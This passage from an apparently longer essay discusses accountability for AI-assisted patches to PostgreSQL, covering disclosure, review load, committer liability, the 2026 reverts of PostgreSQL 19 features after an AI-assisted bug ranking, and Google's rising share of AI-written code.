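A simple label for AI use is less useful when Google encourages engineers to use AI heavily. If 95 of an engineer's 100 patches have the label, it sets apart only the other five. Reviewers can't give special attention to nearly every patch, and they will soon stop noticing the label. Cloudberry's threshold delays this by excluding minor help, but not for long if models also write most of the substantial code.

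At that point, saying what the person did is more informative. One engineer may have designed the page layout, written the recovery code and worked out the test results, while another accepted the model's design and ran the tests once. Both would put "Assisted-by: LLM" on their patches, but a reviewer would want to treat the patches very differently.

The engineer can say that she used AI in her first email to pgsql-hackers, in two or three sentences, even if PostgreSQL has no rule requiring it. If she waits until a reviewer notices a code comment that looks AI-written, she will have to explain why she didn't mention it as well as why the code is right.

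## Getting the patch reviewed and committed

Once the engineer has sent her Bloom filter index to pgsql-hackers, she needs other people to review it, but nobody on the list is obliged to. In January, Borisov (2026) asked in *Non-committer reviews* whether reviews from someone without commit access were any use, and complained that the project was "anarchy", with no one accountable for anything. Lane replied that Borisov was assuming a degree of top-down organization that doesn't exist. People review what interests them or what their employers want, and they choose which patches to write in the same way. Google can hold its engineer accountable for the index, but it can't make a volunteer or a Microsoft employee review it.

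### What reviewers look for

The PostgreSQL wiki's guide for reviewers starts with easy checks, such as whether the patch applies to the current code and includes tests and documentation. Reviewers then ask whether the community wants the feature and whether PostgreSQL already has it. The Bloom filter index could fail here, because PostgreSQL already ships an extension that provides one. The engineer would have to explain what her version adds, which testing alone can't show.

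Next, reviewers try to break the patch. They run it with assertions turned on and look for cases the submitter forgot, then measure its speed in an ordinary build. Reviewers who know C read the code for portability problems and inaccurate comments. The most experienced reviewers consider how the patch fits with the rest of the system. An older PostgreSQL list of what committers check includes three criteria that an AI-written patch can fail even if it passes every test: the code should be as simple as possible, match the style around it and be useful enough to the average user.

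The engineer can make this work easier. In Borisov's thread, the committer Michael Paquier said authors should more often split a patch into several simpler ones, with any tidying of existing code first. She could send the index's page layout and insertion code separately from the code that replays its log records. Edward Yang (2025), a PyTorch developer, is stricter with AI-written code. When a model's fix is hard to understand, Yang tells the model to try another way until the change is obviously correct. Yang argues that reviewers should expect more of authors now that generating code takes so little effort. Yang's approach works well for a ten-line fix, but there may be no obviously correct way to write crash recovery, so the engineer will still have to explain her code.

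### Answering under one's own name

In November 2025, someone using the name BharatDB replied to a pgsql-hackers thread about the archiver, the process that copies finished write-ahead log files to other storage. Haas, who then worked at EDB, asked the sender to stop posting AI-generated emails and patches. He said he didn't mind people using AI to help them write either, though he couldn't speak for anyone else. But he said this sender was "clearly just cutting and pasting", and that the tools weren't yet good enough for that to move PostgreSQL forward. He added that he could paste from an AI himself if he wanted to develop PostgreSQL that way.

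Haas also asked the people sharing the address to stop, and to submit their own work under their own names rather than a chatbot's "work" under a company's name. PostgreSQL credits individuals, not companies, as its commit log and release notes show.

His remark about the quality of the tools is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But his point about doing it himself is stronger now. If a model can answer a reviewer's question well, the reviewer can get the answer sooner by asking a model directly. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, an open-source telephone system, similarly argues that when a submitter has barely engaged with a patch, a reviewer with AI tools could generate it more efficiently. The engineer is useful to reviewers because she knows things the model may not, such as why Google needs the index, which designs she abandoned and which part still worries her.

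Suppose a reviewer asks what happens if PostgreSQL removes a row while a search is reading the same index page. If the engineer doesn't know, she should say so, write an isolation test and report the result. If she pastes in a fluent paragraph from the model, the reviewer has to check the paragraph as well as the code. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a draft policy for the 3D graphics program Blender, compares this to talking to an AI "through a game of telephone".

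PyTorch, a machine-learning library that has received many AI-written patches, set out similar norms in May (PyTorch 2026). Under these norms, someone who has taken the time to write a question deserves an answer from a human. An author may let an agent fix small review comments on its own, but must read every fix and check that it addresses the comment.

A Google engineer is also personally accountable for her patch on the PostgreSQL mailing list. Reviewers can see from her google.com address that she works for Google, but she, rather than "the AlloyDB team", must answer for the patch. A colleague who takes it over should say so and reply under their own name.

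### What a committer takes on

Haas's 2025 PGConf.dev talk about committer review had "an exercise in paranoia" in its title. Percona mentions the talk in *A reponsible role for AI in Open Source projects?* (2026). In a 2024 essay on how hard PostgreSQL is to work on, Haas had already explained why a committer might be paranoid.

Haas's main example was his own feature, incremental backup, which avoids copying the whole database every time. He worked on it for several months in 2023 and committed it on December 20. The next day, he and Lane made four commits to fix defects in it. By January 15 there had been 16 more follow-up commits, only two of them planned. In April, he fixed a bug that could corrupt data for practically anyone who used the feature on a table of 1 GB or more. Two weeks later he fixed another that made some backups impossible to restore. Haas had tested the feature by hand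 and written automated tests, and another developer, Jakub Wartak, had spent an enormous amount of time testing it, but neither had found the bugs, even though the fixes were simple.

A committer takes the same risk with other people's patches. Haas calls this a potential "unfunded liability". He once spent weeks reviewing someone's patch before committing it, then most of the next six to nine months fixing what he had missed. He thought that patch was worth it, but he couldn't spend that much time on a random patch he had no personal interest in.

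AI makes the Bloom filter index easier to write but does little to reduce the risk that the committer will have to fix its bugs. It might even increase that risk, because the committer can't assume that the engineer learned the code by writing it. Before accepting the index, the committer has to judge whether the engineer would find and fix the bugs herself. Her record of fixing earlier patches is better evidence than any promise in her email.

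### How submitter and committer share accountability

After the commit, the engineer is still accountable for the code, and the committer is responsible for accepting it. If the index causes failures on the buildfarm, a group of machines that test committed code on many different systems, the committer has to act quickly. If the engineer can't send a fix in time, the committer may have to write one or revert the commit.

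PostgreSQL's developers already keep track of both a patch's author and its committer. When Haas listed bug-prone features in August 2026, he named both for each feature. His entry for the new table repacking feature, quoted in a reply by Andres Freund, reads "Antonin Houska c/b Álvaro Herrera", where "c/b" evidently means "committed by". According to Haas's essay, someone who commits a patch with major problems gets a fair amount of blowback from other committers who don't want to clean up after them. A Google engineer's careless use of AI can therefore damage the reputation of a committer who never used the model.

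Neither the engineer nor the committer can use the other as an excuse. Krishnamurthy's rule would mean little if the engineer could answer a bug report by saying that a committer had approved the code. Nor could the committer defend a bad design by saying that Google's engineer had vouched for it. The committer does have to rely on the engineer to say where the code came from, while the engineer may know much less than the committer about how it affects the rest of PostgreSQL.

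The engineer's and committer's roles overlap if the committer rewrites part of the patch. The committer can best explain the new lines, but the engineer should read them before they are committed and object if they are wrong, because the commit message will probably credit her. PyTorch likewise requires the original author to read and take ownership of any changes a reviewer makes to their code.

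### How many patches are waiting

Of the 86 patches still open in the July 2026 commitfest, 68 needed a review, 11 were waiting for their authors and seven were ready for a committer. On PostgreSQL's list, 51 of the 68 had no reviewer. Other developers may have commented on some of these by email without signing up as reviewers, but most seem to have had little attention. Twenty-nine of the 68 no longer applied to the current code, so their authors had to update them before anyone could test them properly.

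The oldest of these patches, which adds session variables, had been through 41 commitfests, or about eight years at five a year. It had 13 listed reviewers, so having reviewers doesn't guarantee a decision. Small patches can wait too. A one-line change to a testing script was in its second commitfest. A much larger patch, which added 30,449 lines for a new kind of join, listed four authors but no reviewer.

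In the previous commitfest, which ended in April, committers accepted 183 of 501 patches (37%), according to PostgreSQL's *Commitfest PG19-Final* (2026). In July, the queue was 25% longer, but they accepted only eight more patches, so the rate fell to 30%. We can't attribute the lower rate to AI, because the two commitfests came at opposite ends of the yearly cycle and many patches moved from one to the next.

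No one seems to have published the typical time between a patch's first email and its commit. Andreas Scherbaum and Jimmy Angelakos presented commitfest metrics at PGConf.dev in May and planned to publish the data, but EDB's *PGConf.dev 2026* (2026) describes the talk without giving its numbers. A simple average could also mislead because it would exclude uncommitted patches, such as the session variables patch, which has been through 41 commitfests.

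The number of people writing patches is growing faster than the number who can commit them. Haas counted 266 main authors in 2025, up from 229 in 2024 (LWN's *Haas*, 2026), but there were still only 31 committers, and some do much more than others. Haas estimates that the technical skill alone takes thousands of hours to develop and hundreds more every year to keep up, probably over a thousand. The project therefore can't quickly train more committers when the queue grows.

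According to the PostgreSQL wiki, after adding nobody in April, the committers discussed a template for nominating candidates, a provisional copy of master where people could practice committing, and mentoring for those who want to learn the job. These changes might keep the committers from overlooking good candidates, but are unlikely to shorten the queue soon.

For some patches, committers are the main constraint. In August, Andrey Rachitskiy wrote on pgsql-hackers that reviews were generally easy to get, but getting a committer to notice a bug fix took effort and "a bit of ingenuity". Reviewers seem harder to find for new features, judging by the 51 patches without one. A Google engineer with a large feature may have to wait for both a reviewer and a committer.

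### When writing costs less than reviewing

PostgreSQL committer Tomas Vondra wrote about AI's effect on the project in a blog post, *The AI inversion*. Percona recommended it in February for its insight into how low-quality AI output affects contributors as well as patch reviewers.

Martin Monperrus points out that code review used to work because a colleague could keep up with the few hundred careful lines a competent developer wrote in a day. A model can write as much in seconds. Saffron (2025), who works on the open-source forum program Discourse, adds in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that every incomplete patch takes maintainers' attention away from patches that are ready. If so, a careless patch also hurts other contributors. A newcomer who spent three weeks on a careful patch may get no reply because the likely reviewers are busy with ten careless ones. If the newcomer gives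 up, PostgreSQL loses a future reviewer as well as the patch.

Monperrus predicts that overloaded reviewers will burn out and eventually approve code without checking it. The commitfest figures suggest a different reaction in PostgreSQL, where committers reject very few patches and let many wait. This protects the code better than careless approval would, but it also delays good patches.

### Whether accountability repays the reviewers

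Suppose five people each spend two hours reviewing an AI-written PostgreSQL patch before rejecting it. The submitter can apologize, and her manager can reprimand her, but the reviewers have still lost ten hours. Troxel and the other reviewers of the hamlib patch had a similar experience.

A contributor to *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, objects that keeping a "human in the loop" wouldn't have saved maintainers any work in one case. The contributor had proposed two text functions without knowing about an earlier discussion that counted against them. Writing the functions by hand would have taken about an hour, and checking an AI-written version about five minutes, but the maintainers would have had to review and reject either version.

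For any single patch, the objection is right, because accountability can only affect what happens next. An engineer who expects to send patches for years has a reason not to waste reviewers' time, and reviewers can consider her record before they open her next one. Accountability has much less effect on people who send one patch and disappear. Yang writes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026) that reviewing a teammate's code builds understanding over time, but that reviewers may not want to invest as much in a stranger. Google's regular contributors are closer to teammates.

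Holding engineers accountable also doesn't limit how many good patches they send. An engineer who used to send one careful patch a month might send four with AI, understand all of them and answer every question. She would be following Krishnamurthy's rule, but her patches would need four times as much review.

### Size limits, quick rejection and reviewing in exchange

In June 2026, a PostGIS developer suggested automatically rejecting any patch over a set size from a first-time contributor. Newcomers would have to solve small problems before large ones and show that they planned to stay involved. The limit would be easy to enforce and would block a stranger's 5,000-line generated patch. But it wouldn't have stopped the sprintf() patch, which changed only seven calls. Small changes to PostgreSQL can also be risky. Haas wrote that after 15 years he still couldn't commit a change to a test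 without a serious risk of spending hours or days cleaning up. The limit also wouldn't apply to Google's established contributors, who are most likely to send many good patches.

Reviewers save more time the earlier they can recognize and reject a bad patch. Asterisk may close a patch without further review if it appears fully AI-generated and its author has hardly engaged with it. Santilli took a milder position in the PostGIS debate, saying developers shouldn't feel pressured to accept something too difficult to review. Troxel wanted to reject any patch whose submitter seemed to understand it less well than if they had written it without AI, and admitted this was close to a ban.

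PostgreSQL's reviewers could ask submitters the questions Hamano proposed for Git before reading a patch closely, and stop if the submitter can't answer. They could do this instead of judging whether the patch looks AI-written. A prompt refusal with a reason is also kinder than eight months of silence. But reviewers would sometimes turn away a newcomer who could have learned. Blender's proposal defends teaching new developers even when a reviewer could make the change faster alone, but says reviewers should first know whether they are working with a person.

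Some of the work can happen before anyone writes code, as the Modular contributor wanted. PostgreSQL already asks people to discuss larger ideas first. At PGConf.dev in May, Haas moderated a session where Freund, Lane and another committer, Heikki Linnakangas, gave opinions on patch ideas. If they had told the engineer that the existing Bloom filter extension was enough, nobody would have had to review her version.

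The PostgreSQL community also informally expects submitters to review other people's patches. Johnston told Borisov that people who write patches enter a "soft contract" to do about as much reviewing as they ask of others. This is the best of these remedies for a company that encourages heavy AI use, because the more patches the company sends, the more reviewing it does. Suppose the engineer works 40 hours a week, and each of her patches takes eight hours to review. AI cuts the time she needs to write and check a patch from 16 hours to four.

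| | Patches per week without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| She does no reviewing | 40 / 16 = 2.5 | 40 / 4 = 10 |
| She reviews as much as she asks for | 40 / (16 + 8) ≈ 1.7 | 40 / (4 + 8) ≈ 3.3 |

If she reviewed no patches, she would quadruple her output but need 80 hours of other people's work a week. If she spent as many hours reviewing as others spent on her patches, she would still double her output, but much of the time AI saved her would go to other people's patches.

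Newcomers can't always help reviewers so directly in return. A commenter on LWN described spending more than a week learning enough unfamiliar PostgreSQL code to fix one problem, and doubted that a newcomer could review another patch of similar complexity in less than another week. But Paquier finds even small reviews useful, such as checking that a patch runs, and the engineer can start with those. She shouldn't paste in a model's review unread, since the patch's author would then have to check its comments. She also can't fully return a committer's help, because only another committer can take over the final decision and the liability that comes with it.

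### PyTorch's way of sorting AI code

PyTorch handles AI-written code according to how fully a person has read and understood it. Its May guidance is partly a description of what some team members already do and partly a proposal.

| How people use the AI | What PyTorch expects | Closest case in PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| In place of writing code by hand | The author reads every line, makes the change easy to review and answers questions personally | Any patch to core |
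| To produce many fixes in parallel | Developers agree beforehand that the fixes are worth the reviewing time, and the person running the agents checks the results first | A batch of patches for old bug reports |
| To build something that nobody reads line by line | It stays outside the main repository, behind an interface that a person designed, and a named person answers for it | At most, a separate extension |

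This is more useful than a single rule for all AI-written code, because it matches human checking to the harm a mistake could do. The person responsible for unread code still has to review its overall design, and the team should be able to throw the code away and rewrite it. PyTorch prefers that such code produce results people can verify, so that a bug in it doesn't make the whole system wrong.

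Few PostgreSQL extensions would meet these conditions. A crash in an extension written in C can affect the rest of the server, even if the extension has a clean interface. The Bloom filter index only partly meets the condition about results, because PostgreSQL catches its false matches but not the rows it misses. So the engineer should read the index code even if she publishes it as an extension. Leaving a script that generates test tables unread would be much less risky.

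PyTorch also plans to automate some reviewing. One tool would check each change against a list of rules, a repetitive task that suits a model. Another would automatically approve low-risk changes, but only for maintainers who can already approve changes to those files. A similar approval tool at PostgreSQL wouldn't help Google's engineers, since none of them seems to be a committer.

PostgreSQL could adopt the rule about parallel fixes most easily. A team at Google could set agents to work on hundreds of old PostgreSQL bug reports, and each fix might be correct and worth having. But someone outside Google would have to review every fix, so the team should ask on pgsql-hackers before it starts and offer to review other people's patches in return.

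## Repairing or withdrawing code after it is committed

If a committer accepts the engineer's Bloom filter index, most of the time she is accountable for it is still to come. Haas began fixing his incremental backup feature the day after he committed it and was still finding serious bugs four months later. In 2026, the developers of several PostgreSQL 19 features had a similar experience at the same time, because people were using language models to search the new code for bugs. Their responses are a good guide to what an engineer has to do after a commit.

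### Claude's list of scary features

On August 25, 2026, more than four months after feature freeze, Haas started the pgsql-hackers thread *scary patch contest*. He had asked Claude which patches in version 19 were the scariest, judging by the number and type of bugs fixed since the freeze. He posted Claude's list of six features, after removing a few cutting remarks and some runners-up that didn't worry him, and asked whether the committers should revert any of the six before the release.

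| Feature | What it does | Fixes Claude counted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster foreign-key checks | Checks links between tables with less overhead, partly in batches | About 16 | An author proposed removing the batches and keeping the rest |
| REPACK | Rewrites a table to reclaim space, if necessary while people are using it | 28 | It shipped, with limits |
| Online checksums | Turns the checksums that reveal damaged data on or off without stopping the server | About 25 | Its author reverted it on September 16 |
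| FOR PORTION OF | Changes or deletes a fact for part of the period it covers | 17 | Its committer reverted it on September 15 |
| Property graphs | Lets users query tables as networks of linked items | 17 | An author reverted it on September 7 |
| Statistics import for postgres_fdw | Copies planning statistics from another server | 7 | It seems to have shipped |

Haas had no firm view on what to do. The first three features scared him most, because they are in critical parts of the database and could have many more undiscovered bugs. He thought FOR PORTION OF and the statistics import were less risky, since few users would run into their problems, and the PostgreSQL developer Amit Kapila agreed. But Andres Freund, a committer, noted that someone with few privileges could deliberately attack FOR PORTION OF or property graphs, while only an administrator can switch checksums on or off.

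### Two of the bugs

FOR PORTION OF had a bug that let users get around row-level security, the rules that control which rows each user may see, add or change. Suppose a table gives a customer a 40% discount for all of 2026, and a clerk changes it to 5% for June. PostgreSQL shortens the existing row to cover only June, then inserts two leftover rows that keep the 40% discount for January to May and July to December.

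Suppose also that clerks may update discounts but may not insert any above 10%. The leftover rows break this rule, so PostgreSQL should refuse the whole change. Eisentraut (2026) explains in *Fix RLS checks for FOR PORTION OF leftover rows* that the code had loaded only the rules for updates, so it inserted the leftover rows without checking them. If the clerk deleted June instead, the code loaded no rules for new rows. An administrator testing the feature could easily have missed this, because PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level security to superusers.

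The foreign-key bug could let bad data into a table. A foreign key requires a value in one table to exist in another, such as the customer named on an order. The new code saved up to 64 rows and checked them together, according to the June bug report *PG19 FK fast path*. In unusual situations it could lose track of a batch, and PostgreSQL would then store an order for a customer who didn't exist. The report also describes how a user with no special privileges could make the server write outside its reserved memory. While a batch was half finished, a check could call a function that the user had written.

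Neither the skipped security check nor the skipped foreign-key check produced an error message. An engineer who waits for customers to complain about such bugs may wait for years, and the bad rows will remain after she repairs the code.

### How the authors responded

Daniel Gustafsson, who wrote online checksums with Magnus Hagander, answered Haas in less than an hour and a half: "I'll prepare a revert."

 

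Haas replied that he had meant to start a conversation, and Melanie Plageman, another committer, saw no consensus for a revert yet. Gustafsson posted a draft three days later anyway. He explained that the decision was still open, but that removing a feature takes time and that it was best to prepare for every outcome.

A revert can take a lot of work. Gustafsson's (2026) draft, *Revert online data checksums transitions*, undid all or part of 30 commits and deleted 6,663 lines from 81 files. He kept a few fixes that were useful without the feature, moved one test to another directory so that it would not be deleted, and ran `make check-world` on macOS and Linux. He wanted to leave the feature in master so that people could keep working on it for version 20, and the committers left it there.

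Claude's ranking counted two security fixes against REPACK. Antonin Houska, who wrote REPACK, thought one of them repaired an older problem, and he wasn't sure what the other was. One mistaken entry out of 28 makes little difference to the total, but only someone who knows the code would notice it. An engineer who is accountable for a patch should correct the record when a model attributes someone else's bug to it.

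Houska had been just as open about his own mistake in May. He told Herrera, who had committed REPACK, that he had failed to notice that two log records could appear in an unexpected order. He had no good idea how to fix it, and Herrera concluded that they had to revert the code that depended on that order. As a result, only one REPACK could run at a time without blocking other users of the server. Haas doubted that the project would have accepted the feature with this limit. Gustafsson thought that rejecting it for that reason would mean losing a good feature because it wasn't perfect.

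Amit Langote, who worked on the foreign-key checks, reviewed every fix since the freeze. He explains in *Revert RI fast-path batching from REL_19_STABLE* that developers fixing batching kept returning to the question of when PostgreSQL should check the waiting rows. If they missed one case, a bad row could get in. He therefore proposed removing batching from version 19 and checking one row at a time.

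When Langote ran the remaining tests without batching, one failed because batching had been hiding a bug in the simpler code. He had to fix that bug first. He then asked GPT-6 whether he had missed anything similar. Its answer pointed to another fault, which he confirmed with a reproducer. Kapila reported a third fault, using a test that Claude had helped him write, and Chao Li found that six stray blank lines made one of Langote's tests fail. When Haas asked whether batching was fit to stay in master, Langote reconsidered and suggested removing it there too.

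This is a good example of using AI accountably. Langote asked the model a specific question, checked the answer himself and took responsibility for the original mistake, writing that there were differences from the older code "that we (I) missed".

### Why property graphs came out

Lane was "quite afraid" of property graphs, even though Claude had rated their bugs as less severe. The developers were still discussing fixes that would change the system catalogs, and they can't make such changes in a minor release. Lane was willing to bet dinner that if the feature shipped, someone would find bugs that nobody could fix until version 20. Haas replied that the time to settle the catalogs was well before feature freeze, and that his gut reaction was to revert anything that still needed catalog changes.

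On September 2, Plageman wrote on behalf of the release management team, which oversees each year's release. Deleting a table could leave behind parts of a graph's definition, which could make it impossible to back up or restore the graph. The team was worried because the authors and the community still disagreed about, or hadn't decided, how the feature should behave in several cases. It had not based its view on a review of the code. Removing the feature would let them fix these problems without a deadline.

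Eisentraut, one of the authors, replied the next day, "Ok, let's do it", and asked only whether to revert it from master as well. His revert removed 47 commits from the release, according to Command Prompt's *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19* (2026).

### What the ranking missed

Fontaine (2026) reports in *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* that the committers withdrew five features between August 27 and September 16. In his October post, Haas mentions only three of them, which he calls rather large. Two of the five were not among the six he posted in August, though Claude may have included them in the runners-up he left out.

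One was a command for merging or splitting partitions, the separate pieces in which PostgreSQL can store a large table. Zsolt Parragi had reported five design problems with it in July. Fontaine reproduced one of them by merging two partitions, one of which had a rule against storing the word "forbidden". PostgreSQL rejected the word before the merge and accepted it afterward, without a warning. The other was a set of functions that print the SQL needed to recreate users and databases. They left out passwords and printed some statements in an order that wouldn't work when restoring a whole server.

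Claude's ranking counted bugs that developers had already fixed, so it could easily miss serious design problems that nobody had tried to fix. REPACK shipped even though it had the most fixes of any feature on the list.

FOR PORTION OF, which Haas had considered less risky, was withdrawn because it could lose a user's change. In the discount example, suppose one clerk changes the discount for January to March while another tries to change it for November. The second change has to wait for the first, and by then the original row covers only January to March. The second clerk's statement can't see the new row for April to December, because PostgreSQL inserted it after the statement began. The statement therefore changes nothing, and PostgreSQL reports that no rows changed but doesn't raise an error.

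The authors had already described the problem in the documentation, with a workaround in which users lock the relevant rows first. Freund (2026), in *FOR PORTION OF code review*, found it on September 10 by reading the code himself. He wrote that lost updates were not acceptable "whatsoever", even if documented. He also doubted that the workaround was reliable, although it worked when Fontaine tried it in a simple case. Freund suggested making PostgreSQL report an error so that programs could try again. Eisentraut didn't find the feature convincing with that limitation, and thought it was too late in the beta period to look for alternatives. He reverted the feature five days after Freund's review.

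If a feature can silently lose data in ordinary use, the engineer accountable for it has to repair or withdraw it, even if she has documented the problem.

Some people wanted to save the features by delaying the release. JD, the founder of Command Prompt, proposed waiting until spring 2027, since no customers had said they needed version 19 and most people weren't even using version 18. That would have given the authors more time but held back everything that was ready. The project released a smaller version 19 in November, a month or two later than usual.

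### What the commit counts show

In Haas's counts for April 8 to September 25, commits for the coming release rose from 724 to 1,169, raising their share of all commits to master from 70% to 81%.

His figures also give a rough idea of how much of the increase came from older code. When developers repair the previous release, they normally make the same repair in the coming one. Subtracting the first group from the second leaves the commits that affected only the coming release and master:

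| Where the commits went | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous release, the coming release and master | 248 | 433 | +185 |
| The coming release and master | 476 | 736 | +260 |
| Master only | 313 | 274 | −39 |
| All commits to master | 1,037 | 1,443 | +406 |

About 42% (185) of the 445 extra commits to the coming release also went into a version people were already using. If a new model makes old bugs easier to find, the engineer may therefore face a rush of bug reports long after her feature ships.

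These are counts of commits, not bugs, since one commit can fix several bugs and others only change documentation or remove a feature. "Back-patched" is also a loose description of the 1,169 commits, because the new release usually doesn't get its own branch until around the start of July, and before then a single commit applies to both the release and master.

The project's minor releases show a similar increase. According to draft announcements, the updates in May 2026 fixed over 60 bugs and those in August fixed over 110. Katz wrote in *2026-08-13 release announcement draft* (2026) that August's total was "by far" the most he had ever seen. By mid-November, posts on Planet PostgreSQL's *Latest Blog Posts* (2026) discussed version 18.7, two updates after August's 18.5. The quarterly schedule would normally have produced only one update in that time.

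Haas writes that security problems and other bugs in older versions took up time that developers would have spent reviewing version 19, so they took longer to work out which features to revert. He adds that models can draft fixes, but the fixes aren't always correct or up to PostgreSQL's standards, so people still have to review and commit them.

### What the episode says about AI

The episode is evidence about AI finding bugs in code written mostly by people, not evidence that AI-written code is unusually buggy. Gustafsson pointed out that developers had written, reviewed and tested most of version 19's large features, and perhaps all of them, before AI tools were available or nearly as good as they are now.

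Plageman suggested that models were helping people find more bugs sooner, so a long list of fixes might no longer be a sign that many bugs remained. Suppose a new feature has 50 bugs. If testers find and fix 15 before the release, 35 reach users. If the testers use AI and fix 35, only 15 reach users, but the feature has more than twice as many fixes and looks much worse in a ranking like Claude's.

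The figures for older code support her explanation. Most of the commits to the previous release repaired code that was already in version 18, so careless work on version 19 can't explain the rise in those commits.

But Plageman's argument doesn't show that any particular feature was safe to release. Haas replied that the important questions were whether real users would run into the remaining bugs and whether developers could fix them in a minor release. He also doubted her impression that online checksums had needed no more fixes than other features of similar size.

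Kapila thought that AI had made it easier for people to understand the code, find problems and suggest solutions. He expected this to make PostgreSQL more stable in the long run, despite the extra repairs in the short run, and hoped that developers would use AI more before committing. He also said that REPACK needed many fixes partly because it was committed close to the freeze. Whether a person or an AI writes a feature, committing it late leaves less time to find its bugs before the freeze.

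Richard Guo was more disappointed, because he had expected AI assistance to make new features more stable by feature freeze and it hadn't. Gustafsson's point about timing was a good reply to Guo, since developers could hardly have benefited from tools they didn't yet have. Still, Guo's remark shows that finding bugs after the freeze is a poor substitute for finding them before it.

Version 20, which has its feature freeze in April 2027, will be a better test. Even then, counting fixes won't show whether AI-written code is worse, because the tools for finding bugs will also have improved. Developers would need to compare AI-written patches with similar patches that people wrote, which they can do only if submitters have said how they used AI.

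### Staying reachable and drafting fixes

The engineer has to be reachable when people find problems with her code. FOR PORTION OF was removed only five days after Freund reviewed it, so an author on a two-week vacation could have missed the whole discussion. Before she goes away, she should tell the list which colleague can answer for the index. She should also give the project an email address that she will keep if she leaves Google.

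The engineer doesn't have to write every fix herself. Chao Li wrote most of the fix for the row-level security bug, and Paul Jungwirth, who wrote FOR PORTION OF, contributed to the fix and reviewed it. It added 25 lines to the server's code and about 240 other lines, most of them tests. The engineer can help a committer most by sending a reproducer, a fix for each affected branch and a test that fails without the fix. A model can draft all of these, but she has to check them as carefully as the original patch.

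When a bug is reported, the engineer should also look for similar bugs. In the foreign key bug that Kapila reported, a column treated "abc" and "ABC" as equal, but the new code treated them as different. The Bloom filter index could have the same problem. If it set bits based on the exact spelling, a search for "abc" would miss a row containing "ABC". After fixing this, she should check other data types in which equal values can look different, such as the numbers 1.0 and 1.00.

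Correcting the formula would not repair existing indexes, which would still contain the wrong bits. She would have to tell users to rebuild them and make sure the release notes said so. This is a normal part of repairing a database. Three of the problems the project fixed in August could require users to take extra steps after updating.

### Proposing a revert

The engineer should propose a revert if the index can silently give wrong answers and she can't repair it in time. She should also consider a revert if the repair would change the system catalogs after the release, or if the same kind of bug keeps coming back, as it did with batching. Reverting during the beta period is much better than reverting after the release.

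She can follow Gustafsson's example and prepare the patch while others are still deciding. She knows which later fixes depend on the index and which ones the project should keep. She should also correct the documentation. The release notes for version 19 still listed the partition command several days after the committers had removed it, so a user could have planned an upgrade around it.

An engineer who proposes a revert doesn't have to insist on it. Haas and Plageman both wanted more discussion when Gustafsson first offered to revert, and REPACK stayed in because several developers thought it was worth having despite its limits. The engineer's job is to tell the committers honestly what is wrong, what she can fix and how long it will take.

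### Handing over the code

Engineers can keep working on PostgreSQL after changing jobs, as Haas did when he moved from EDB to Databricks. But a Google engineer's new job may leave no time for the index, and users will still need someone to repair it.

The project supports each major version for about five years. PostgreSQL 14, which came out in 2021, was due to stop receiving fixes on November 12, 2026. If the index ships with version 20 in the fall of 2027, people may report bugs in that version until 2032. Later versions will probably contain the same code, so the work could last much longer.

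Before she leaves, the engineer should find someone who agrees to take over and have that person explain the index to her without a model's help. She should pass on her design notes, open bug reports, and any part of the code that worries her. Her saved prompts and drafts will help if someone asks where the code came from, but they can't replace an understanding of how it works. Her successor should then introduce themselves on pgsql-hackers.

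If nobody will take over the index, she should tell the committers while she still has time to answer their questions. They can then decide whether to maintain it themselves or remove it.

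## What Google must do for the rule to work

An engineer who leaves Google can ask a colleague to take over the Bloom filter index, but only a manager can give that colleague time to maintain it. The rule also depends on much else that managers control. An engineer can choose how carefully she reads a patch, but Google decides how much code to expect from her, which AI tools she may use and what to reward in her performance review.

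### The argument for the rule

The case for holding the engineer accountable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for every change to the code.
2. A language model cannot.
3. The engineer chose to use the model and could have checked its output.
4. So the engineer must answer for the change.

The need for a named person is easy to defend. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses what Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of telling who is responsible for a failure when many people have worked on a computer system. Nissenbaum also listed blaming the computer as a barrier to accountability. Naming one engineer for each patch addresses both problems. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice.

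The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the engineer had a real choice about using AI and a real chance to check its code. With one short patch and no deadline, she had both. That is less clear if Google expects her to use AI, if models produce code faster than she can read it, or if agents do most of the work unattended.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that only the engineer should be accountable. A manager who sets a target that the engineer can meet only by skimming the code should be accountable for that choice.

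### How much of Google's code AI writes

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, according to IT Brief UK. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025.

Google's engineers probably have three to nine times as much AI-written code to check as in 2024, unless the company's total output has fallen or its engineers now write more by hand. Suppose they produced 100 lines in 2024, 25 of them from AI. AI now writes three quarters of the code. If the total is still 100 lines, AI writes 75 of them, or three times as many as before. If engineers still write 75 lines by hand, those are now only a quarter of the total, so AI writes 225 lines, or nine times as many.

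Pichai's figure covers the whole company, so the share could be quite different for database engineers. The figure also depends on how Google counts a function that a model drafted and a person rewrote. An engineer can approve code after reading every line or after a quick look, so approvals don't show how well anyone checked it.

Faster work may also leave engineers less time to review code. Pichai described a complicated code migration that took a sixth of the time it would have needed a year earlier. According to Capacity, AI agents handled planning, orchestration and execution. In July, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that a team working on Chrome expected to finish two years' work in three months. If the amount of code and the number of people are the same, someone who would have read code for one hour a day now has to read it for eight.

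The Chrome team may not need to read that much, because it is refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Developers can run the same tests before and after, and a different result probably means a mistake. A new PostgreSQL feature has no earlier version to compare with, so the Chrome team's speed is a poor guide to how fast an engineer can safely produce a new index.

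People who use AI may also have less of the uninterrupted time needed to understand a long patch. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers. After workers adopted AI tools, their time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%, while their time on email and chat more than doubled. This doesn't prove that AI caused the change, and the figures aren't specific to programmers.

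### Whether using AI is a choice

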